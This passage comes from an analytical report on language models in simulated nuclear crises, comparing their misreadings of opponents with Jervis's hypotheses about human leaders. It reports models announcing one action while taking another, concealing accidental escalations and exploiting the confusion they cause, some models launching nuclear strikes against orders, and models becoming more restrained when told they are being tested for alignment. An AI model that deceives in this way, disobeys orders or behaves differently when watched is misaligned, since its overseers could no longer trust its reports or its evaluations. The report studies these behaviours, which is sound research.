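Each turn has three stages. A model first reflects on the situation, including whether the opponent's actions have matched its announcements. It then forecasts the opponent's next action. Finally, it chooses a signal, which is the action it announces, and a real action, which may be different. The opponent sees the signal only after the turn ends, so the signal can build or damage the model's reputation but can't warn or deceive the opponent about the current move.

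The models choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. Each action has a hidden value between −95 and 1,000. A major conventional assault is worth 80, the first use of a nuclear weapon 450, and a threat to destroy cities 850. Both sides act at the same time. The side whose action has the higher value gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points wins outright.

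Any action at the nuclear end of the scale also has a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that moves the action up by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident learns that the escalation was unintended.

One side's territorial gain is the other's loss, so the scoring has no shared benefit from cooperation like the one in a stag hunt. Both models may still prefer to avoid nuclear war, but the scoring gives them little reason to. In this game, misreading an opponent can therefore change who wins more easily than turn peace into conflict.

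### Forecast errors that changed little

| Model | Average size of error | Average direction | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed, and Gemini tended to predict more aggression. These averages depend heavily on the turns in which a player resorted to nuclear weapons, because the scale is uneven. Eleven conventional options lie between 3 and 100, while a single step near the top can be worth 100 points or more.

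Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns, and GPT-5.2 lost all four that it played against other models. Payne compares its forecasts to the wishful thinking of leaders before the First World War, but it might have lost even with better forecasts. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude was looking for hesitation and would interpret restraint as weakness, but it held back anyway. If it preferred losing territory to risking nuclear war, restraint was close to a dominant strategy, so its forecasting errors made little difference.

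Payne suggests that this preference came from training on human ratings, which may reward diplomatic language, but says that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

The games between copies of the same model also suggest that preferences mattered more than accuracy. Two copies of GPT-5.2 mostly believed each other's announcements and played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Claude also found each other highly credible, but both escalated quickly and one won by turn 7. An opponent that believes a threat may back down or strike harder, depending on its preferences. However, the two pairs played different scenarios, which may explain some of the contrast.

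### When past restraint misled opponents

In the other twelve games, the side with more territory at a fixed deadline won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in these games and won six of the eight it played. Four of those wins followed a serious error by its opponent. The numbers in the table are the values of the actions.

| Scenario and turn | Opponent | Opponent's forecast | GPT-5.2's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
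| Standoff, turn 11 of 12 | Claude | Nuclear demonstration (250) | Threat to destroy cities (850) |
| Resource race, turn 15 of 15 | Claude | Major conventional assault (80) | Limited nuclear use (450) |
| Regime survival, turn 19 of 20 | Gemini | All-out conventional war (100) | Several nuclear strikes (725) |
| First strike, turn 5 of 15 | Gemini | Nuclear threat (350) | Final nuclear warning (950) |

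Accidents then raised GPT-5.2's choices in the last two games to full-scale nuclear war.

These errors probably affected the results. In the standoff, Claude was ahead by 3.98 points and read GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Territory shifts according to the gap between the two players' actions, so Claude could have protected most of its lead by matching the threat. It was willing to go that far, since it reached exactly 850 in ten of its fourteen games. Claude was a contingent player here, and it misjudged the action its own best choice depended on. The effect on the results is an inference from the rules, because the tournament didn't replay any turn with a corrected forecast.

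GPT-5.2's opponents had judged its past behaviour correctly, but they wrongly treated its restraint as a fixed trait when it depended on how much time was left. Naive learners make a similar mistake when they treat each other's behaviour as fixed.

Payne writes that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation, but leaves open whether it meant to. GPT-5.2's stated reason for using a nuclear weapon in the resource race was that it was behind and had no later turn in which to recover. It could have reasoned this way without planning to lull Claude into complacency.

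A failed forecast also doesn't prove a false belief, as in Stein's example of Kennedy. Each model had to name a single action, so a model that put the chance of a nuclear strike at 30 percent would still forecast restraint. In the first-strike game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might hide a real strike, but then forecast only a threat. This doesn't show whether Gemini misjudged the odds or judged them well and prepared for the wrong outcome.

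### Accidents that nobody admitted

Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, although the prompts invited models to consider doing so. Opponents might not have believed such an admission. Some models tried to exploit the confusion instead. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now thought it more reckless than it was, and planned to use that impression to keep the territory it had gained.

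Opponents generally treated accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain others' behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. The published percentages imply that actions exceeded the announced level by at least 50 points about 105 times, and that accidents could account for at most 46 of these (44 percent). A model that knew the accident rate and saw a sudden jump therefore had good reason to consider that it might be an accident.

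One example in the paper points the other way. Gemini thought Claude was aggressive because Claude's actions had exceeded its announcements in four of the last five turns. Even at the highest accident rate, four or more accidents in five turns would happen only about 0.2 percent of the time, so Gemini was right to see intent in at least some of those moves.

It's hard to tell whether misread accidents changed any results, because only three games without accidents were available for comparison. Even without being misread, accidents twice took GPT-5.2 to a full-scale nuclear war that it had not chosen.

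Two features of the design made matters worse. Accidents could only escalate the conflict, so there was no equivalent of the accidental gift that can correct a false belief about a tit-for-tat player. The chance of an accident also rose with the model's own estimate of the risk of miscalculation, from 5 percent if the model rated that risk low to 15 percent if it rated it high.

### Unused concessions and dramatic prompts

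No model chose any of the eight options below the starting position, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The most accommodating action chosen was to return forces to where they had been before the crisis, which models did 45 times, or in 6.9 percent of choices. Payne suggests that the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation, or that training makes escalation easier to learn than capitulation.

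A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, conceding lowers the value of a side's action, which leaves it with less territory than holding its position would, whatever the opponent does. The models couldn't see these values, but they saw territory change after each turn, so they could have refused to concede even if they had understood each other perfectly.

The scoring also encouraged nuclear use. Until one side had used a nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities counted for no more than an ordinary nuclear threat. This makes it harder to conclude from the tournament that models have only a weak taboo against nuclear weapons.

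The prompts added to the pressure. In the alliance scenario, they included a warning that appearing weak would cause allies to defect. In the first-strike scenario, each side's prompt stated that the other was preparing a massive nuclear attack and that hesitation meant annihilation. Neither side had decided to attack when the game began, so the experiment gave each side a false belief about its opponent's intentions.

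The models did not all accept the warning. Gemini launched a full-scale nuclear attack against GPT-5.2 on turn 4, saying its chance to act pre-emptively was running out. Claude, playing against Gemini, noted significant gaps in the intelligence and opened by pulling its forces back. Gemini then de-escalated as well, which avoided an immediate war, but Claude later escalated step by step and won.

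Some of the models' insights into one another may also have come from their briefings. On turn 3 of one game, GPT-5.2 described Gemini as erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk. The briefing on the leader of Gemini's side had used almost the same words before the first move, although Payne presents such descriptions as products of play.

The effect of deadlines is also uncertain, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. Payne acknowledges this but thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to point to time pressure. In earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate, which supports that view. But it made its most extreme choice in the table on turn 5 of 15, long before the deadline, so the warning of an imminent attack seems a likelier cause.

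The tournament had only 21 games, so one unusual decision can noticeably change a model's record. As Payne expected, newer models have replaced the three that played, and they may not share those models' individual styles.

### Earlier wargames and simple ways to reduce escalation

An early study of language models in wargames, which are rule-based simulations of conflict, was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024). It tested five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, a single model played all eight countries. Over 14 simulated days, the countries chose among 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack.

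All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Arms races developed, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The models sometimes cited deterrence or the advantage of striking first as reasons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. They also describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar risks in 12 newer models, and better reasoning did not remove these risks. Some of those models launched nuclear strikes against orders.

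Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, asked how easily a user could reduce this behaviour. They repeated the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' wargame with Mistral 7B, a small open model they expected to escalate readily, and ran each condition ten times. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

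| Condition | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | | 8% |
| Instruction to plan for unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. Lowering it had a large effect, which suggests that some escalation came from choices the model made only occasionally. Another country may read such a choice as deliberate.

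The summary of research included a warning that adversaries might misinterpret the language model's actions and see its weapons as threatening. This is the central lesson of the spiral model, but the summary reduced escalation by only 8 percent. Asking the language model to write about ways to de-escalate before it acted worked much better. The warning apparently did little unless the language model also had to plan around the risk of being misread.

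Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that a short instruction can change a model's behaviour, but not that the new behaviour is wise, because they did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives. They also gave every country the same instruction. GPT-5.2's losses in the open-ended games suggest that a restrained model might lose to an opponent without such an instruction. Some escalation remained even in the best conditions, where scores on the final day fell by about 40 percent, from 11.1 to between 6.5 and 6.7.

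### Changing the goal, the language or the run

In later work, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) asked how much escalation comes from the models and how much from the games. They simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The models set their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, even after Red received additional tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

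That change altered Red's goal without making either side's view of the other less accurate. The result suggests that a model's assigned goal can matter more than its ability to read an opponent. However, League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's both in its goals and in letting players choose their moves freely, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

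They contrast their explanation with the one in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), which attributes escalation to training text that contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. Both explanations could be true, because a model might have learned many ways to escalate but use them only when its goal requires winning.

Escalation in simulations often stops short of all-out war. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and most crises ended in stalemate, a pause or coercive bargaining.

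Models may also choose nuclear war when the opponent poses no threat. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move of a ten-round game. Only their side had nuclear weapons, the other side could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory, so the models did not need to guess what the other side would do. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English-language runs of each of the three scenarios, even when it was already certain to win. The same model never deliberately chose full-scale nuclear war in Payne's tournament, where the opponent could strike back.

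The language of the prompt made a large difference to some models. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. When its side was already winning, the rates were 40 percent and zero. In another test of the winning position, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Claude which language to reason in. Claude launched in 93 percent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 percent when reasoning in Japanese. The strategic situation was the same in both languages, so a different view of the opponent probably does not explain the gap. In Japanese, Claude often wrote about the moral consequences of a strike, a subject that was not in the prompt.

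The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios written by experts. It tested single decisions, with no opponent that responds. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Actual use was rare. Gemini chose it most often, at 1.9 percent.

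These rates are much lower than the 95 percent of games in which Payne found nuclear weapons were used, but a long game offers many chances to use them. The tournament's games averaged almost 16 turns, with two decisions in each. If every decision carried an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games that long would include it. The number of decisions could therefore account for a good part of the 95 percent. The rest presumably reflects the rules, the prompts and the way each side's escalation provoked the other's.

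Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. If a model can answer the same question differently between runs, even an opponent that understands it perfectly will sometimes predict the wrong move. Some of the forecast errors in Payne's tournament probably arose this way, and reading the other side's intentions better would not have prevented them.

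## Human leaders and learned agents compared

Some language models in simulated crises made mistakes familiar from diplomatic history, such as taking an opponent's accidents for deliberate moves. In 1968 Jervis set out fourteen hypotheses about how governments misread one another, drawing on historical cases and laboratory psychology. Five of them have clear counterparts in learned agents. According to these five, leaders fit new evidence to what they already believe. They overestimate how hostile other states are, and how centralised and deliberate those states are. They overrate their own influence on others, and they assume that others can see their peaceful aims.

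### Evidence that fits what one expects

In April 1940, Britain and Norway detected German ships moving towards Norway. Officials expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and the ships' early course seemed to confirm this. That course fitted an invasion of Norway equally well, and the invasion surprised both governments.

Interpreting evidence in light of earlier beliefs isn't always a mistake. Jervis points out that no theory explains every fact, so it would be unwise to revise a well-supported one at every anomaly. In his view, Winston Churchill and Chamberlain each fitted ambiguous Nazi actions into his own theory, and Churchill's turned out to be right. But Jervis expects leaders to hold on to a view too long more often than they give it up too soon.

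Later experiments support this hypothesis better than most of the others. In 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it didn't. Each group found the study that supported its view more convincing.

A Bayesian agent also weighs new evidence against earlier beliefs, which is why the Reciprocator forgives an old partner for a refusal that would make it stop helping a stranger. Such an agent would interpret the German ships correctly as long as its list of possible plans included an invasion. If both plans would send ships along the same course, seeing them there wouldn't change the probability of either plan. But if invasion isn't on the list, no evidence can make the agent expect one. Jervis draws a similar distinction. British leaders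 in the 1930s knew that a ruler could have unlimited ambitions but didn't think Hitler had them, while China in the mid-nineteenth century had no concept that fitted the Western powers. Jervis expects misperception to be hardest to correct when the concept is missing.

Reinforcement learners get their expectations from their training partners, which is why the agents in the landmark game failed with unfamiliar partners. Jervis cites a comparable experiment with people, where advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners. The experiment shows that training had changed what the students were ready to see, but not which group was more accurate.

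### Hostility and hidden plans

Jervis thought that leaders more often see a threat that isn't there than overlook a real one. This is hard to test on governments because a researcher has to know what the other side really intended. Laboratory evidence is mixed. In Fudenberg and colleagues' noisy prisoner's dilemma, many people gave their partner the benefit of the doubt after a first defection, although they had far less to lose than a government.

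Language models don't share a consistent bias towards seeing hostility. In Payne's tournament, Gemini expected too much aggression and GPT-5.2 too little. But a prompt can easily make models more suspicious. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games about control of Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. In the English-language games, escalation fell almost to its usual level when the prompt instead stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. Some of the extra escalation may have been a reasonable response to a real threat rather than a misperception, but few leaders would change their view of a rival so much because of a few sentences in a briefing.

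In his hypothesis about centralisation, Jervis argues that governments assume someone planned another state's policy because they see the finished policy but not the bargaining, confusion and disobedience behind it. Language models make a related mistake about individuals. In 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues found that several models predicted people would choose between gambles more rationally than they really do. When the models inferred what someone wanted from that person's choices, their inferences closely matched human ones, so the models may have learned this mistake from human writing. Designers can build the same error into systems that use inverse reinforcement learning.

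Anyone facing a learned agent can also make this mistake. In the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, DeepSeek gave the same answer in all five runs for only 25 percent of escalation prompts, compared with 72 percent for Gemini. An opponent who took one of DeepSeek's choices for settled policy would be overlooking the part chance played in it.

### Influence and openness

According to Jervis, leaders tend to take credit when another state does what they want. When it does something they don't want, they blame its motives and overlook their own part in provoking it. Psychologists have studied the broader idea that people explain others' behaviour by character and their own by circumstances. In a 2006 review of 173 studies, Bertram Malle found almost no such tendency overall, but it did appear for negative events. This exception fits Jervis's view of how leaders explain unwelcome behaviour.

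LOLA agents in the tandem game overrate their influence in much the same way, while naive learners ignore theirs. When B misreads A's peaceful act and retaliates, a contrite player or a Reciprocator in A's place treats B as at fault, as Jervis's leaders would. Pride plays no part in these agents' errors, which come from a wrong model of the other agent or from missing information about what that agent observed. Jervis similarly attributes part of the human error to leaders knowing much more about their own contribution to another state's decision than about the other influences on it.

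The last of the five hypotheses, that leaders think their aims are obvious, has good experimental support among individuals. In a 1998 study by Thomas Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and Victoria Medvec, people who told lies overestimated how often their listeners would detect them. In his 1982 article *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis gives the example of Theodore Roosevelt, who in 1907–08 described America's dispute with Japan as tense so that Britain would restrain the Japanese. The British instead concluded that Washington needed a warning. Jervis suggests that every government should have an office that reconstructs how its adversaries see the world.

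This error is built into the Reciprocator, which assumes that its partner saw the same events. Elbaum and Panter found that warning a language model about the problem may do little to help. None of Payne's models explained an accident to its opponent.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

Early US military efforts to replace human wargame players with computer models led to more "rational" play but also more use of nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human players with language models by putting 214 national security experts and three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, through the same fictional crisis in separate games.

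The experts had backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the military or government. They formed 48 teams and advised the US president in a crisis set in 2026, in which an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation.

In the first move, each team recommended a response and rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained. In the second move, the teams learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice and that it had misfired, causing casualties among the militia. They then planned a response to a China that was trying either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

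Each language model simulated whole teams of six players, writing their discussion and then choosing their actions. It played 80 games in each version of the experiment. China's behaviour affected the choices of the experts and all three models. The weapon's accuracy affected neither the experts nor the models, and the crew's training affected only GPT-3.5.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, meaning that the difference was not statistically significant. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so by this count the two more capable models resembled the experts less than GPT-3.5 did. With only 48 human teams, the study could have missed some real differences.

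In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically. After the misfire, all three models were more likely to increase defence production. Including the president's priorities in the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

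Lamparth and colleagues also compared how teams behaved in the second move, depending on what they had done in the first.

| Players | Chance of aggression after an aggressive first move | Chance of aggression after a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

The experts were the most likely to stay restrained if they started that way, although the difference from GPT-4 is within the margin of error.

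Human and simulated teams differed more clearly in their discussions than in their actions. Simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to. Lamparth and colleagues called this a "farcical harmony". A simulated team's choices did not change significantly when all its members were described as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. Human advisers can give a leader rival interpretations of what an opponent wants, but the simulated discussions added almost nothing to the model's first interpretation.

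The experiment recorded players' actions but not their beliefs about China, so it can't show whether experts or models read intentions better. The misfire was an accident in this report's sense, but the players' own side caused it. It would have been more revealing to ask whether the players realised that China might think it was deliberate.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Much larger tests followed, but most compared models only with one another. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, varying the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions. When the only choice was whether to use force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China,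 India or Russia.

In the 2026 nuclear benchmark, the eight newer models instead gave the United States the least forceful advice. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 10 percent of escalation answers when advising the United States and in 31 percent when advising North Korea. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the earlier benchmark covered force in general.

Both benchmarks changed the country that the model advised, but neither tested whether the model's view of an adversary was accurate. They show that models associate particular countries with more or less forceful behaviour. A model could misread an opponent if it expected the same behaviour from it, though some of these associations may be accurate. In a sample that Jensen and colleagues reviewed by hand, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Neither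 benchmark included human answers, and both papers suggest collecting them from experts.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people, though the people were students. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, faced the same choices as groups of students in four teaching simulations, which covered the Middle East, the rivalry between the United States and China over Taiwan, the Arctic, and an American wildfire. Each group represented one country or organisation and, in each round, chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options.

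In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. Random choices from menus of this size would match the students' 17 to 33 percent of the time, so second-round agreement was close to chance. Agreement was highest in the wildfire simulation and lowest in the Arctic one.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models update their strategies differently from people as a crisis becomes more complex. But the student participants discussed the results of the first round before making their second set of choices, while the prompt asked each model to choose for both rounds in a single answer. The models may have diverged from the students because they did not have the first-round results. Each model also chose for all the actors in a simulation, so it had no independent opponent to misread.

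Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The models justified about a third of their choices mainly by the need for stability and de-escalation, and seldom made openly adversarial arguments. Their actions were sometimes harsher than these explanations suggest, so someone who relied on the explanations might misread the models' intentions. Claude, for example, favoured sanctions and supply-chain restrictions where the students preferred closer economic alignment with partners.

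### What a leader has that an agent lacks, and the reverse

Jervis warned that people and organisations can become attached to an image of an adversary because their work depends on it. He thought the CIA, for example, tended to interpret information as showing that its own techniques were still needed. A learned agent has no career to protect and no voters to face, so it should be easier to correct. But the officials who choose the model and write its prompt still have careers, and they may prefer an agent that agrees with them.

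A prompt can also reintroduce a domestic audience. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 language models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Strong domestic support raised their willingness about half as much as a high chance of success did.

The people testing a model can become another kind of audience. When Chupilkin added one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, all 20 models became less willing to start a war, and average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3. An observer who saw only these answers would expect more restraint than the models show without the added sentence. The misperception would be the observer's rather than the models', and comparing several models would not reveal it because they all shifted in the same direction.

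Operators can control what a learned agent remembers, which no one can do for a human leader. Anthony Eden resigned from the British government over appeasement, and later events proved him right. Jervis thinks this probably made Eden more likely to see other opponents, such as Egypt's President Nasser, as new Hitlers. Eden couldn't put that experience aside, but an operator can delete a false report from an agent's record and ask for a new judgement. An operator can also show a fresh copy of the agent all the evidence at once. Jervis expected this to help people, because they can explain away contradictory facts more easily when the facts arrive one at a time. Control over memory should therefore make misperception easier to correct, as long as someone knows which report is false, but not necessarily rarer. Deleting a report doesn't remove what a model learned in training. In Acemoglu and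 Wolitzky's model, short memories also allow new conflicts to start, even though they end old ones.

Using copies of one model makes errors more correlated. Suppose a leader consults five advisers and follows the majority. If each has a 20 percent chance of misreading the opponent and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 6 percent of the time. If the advisers are five copies of a model that always make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 20 percent of the time, as if the leader had asked only one of them.

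Real copies fall somewhere in between, because some of their errors are random. In the nuclear benchmark, 78 percent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts where its five runs were split between nuclear and non-nuclear choices. Asking again would reveal much of that instability, but not a bias that affects every run. Asking a different developer's model might also miss such a bias, since seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea. Jervis recommended devil's advocates who really believed the unpopular view. Giving copies of one model different personalities seems to be a poor substitute, judging by Lamparth's harmonious teams, although newer models may be better at disagreeing.

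If two opposing sides use the same model, however, the copies could misread each other less often because they share habits. Each copy could predict the other by working out what it would do in the other's position, but only if it knew the other's instructions and information. A copy that assumed the other had the same goal could badly mispredict what the other would do.

Some errors are easier to find when reasoning is written down. Jervis advised decision-makers to state their assumptions and predictions in advance so that they would notice when they were wrong. Leaders have good reasons not to put these in writing, but Payne's models wrote theirs down every turn, and Chupilkin used agents' private reasoning to study why they attacked. An opponent usually can't read this reasoning, so even if it gives the real reasons, it helps a side find its own mistakes more than it helps that side prove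 its peaceful intentions.

The most useful difference for this subject may be that a learned agent's decisions can easily be repeated. Nobody can rerun July 1914 to apply Stein's test of whether a misperception mattered, but researchers could return a learned agent to the moment before a decision, replace its false belief with a true one and repeat the choice many times. If the agent still attacked just as often, the false belief was not the cause. The method would need little more than the saved records of a tournament like Payne's. However, repetition makes misperception easier to correct only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, and Chupilkin's experiment gives reason to doubt that it does.

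People set a learned agent's goals, whereas a government's aims emerge from bargaining among officials, and sometimes nobody can state them precisely. An operator could in principle show an opponent the agent's exact instructions. This would make misperception rarer if the opponent believed that the instructions were genuine and that the agent would follow them, but neither is easy to prove. The instructions can also pass on a misperception from the person who writes them, as the prompts in Payne's first-strike scenario did.

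### Errors learned from people

Language models learn from human writing, which is the strongest reason to doubt that they will read intentions better than leaders do. Much of that writing comes from people who made the mistakes Jervis described, or who had reasons to exaggerate an enemy's hostility. Historians also write more about crises that led to war than about suspicions that came to nothing. Panda and Reddie explain models' escalation in a similar way.

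Some evidence supports this concern. GPT-4-Base escalated the most of the five models in Rivera and colleagues' wargame, and according to Elbaum and Panter, it was the only one without further training based on human feedback. This suggests that the original training text encourages escalation and that later training reduces it, though a comparison with a single model can't settle the matter. Touchent found that Claude was more restrained when it reasoned in Japanese, which is consistent with models absorbing attitudes from the texts in each language.

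But GPT-5.2's optimism and the cooperative language in Solopova's simulations suggest that models don't simply reproduce human suspicion. Training on human ratings may replace inherited suspicion with misplaced trust, which an aggressive opponent could exploit. Human writing also contains advice on avoiding misperception, such as Jervis's. A short warning of this kind had little effect on Elbaum and Panter's small model, but the model escalated much less when it had to write about de-escalation first. A model may therefore have learned both to misperceive and how to avoid misperception, but still need a prompt that makes it apply the advice.
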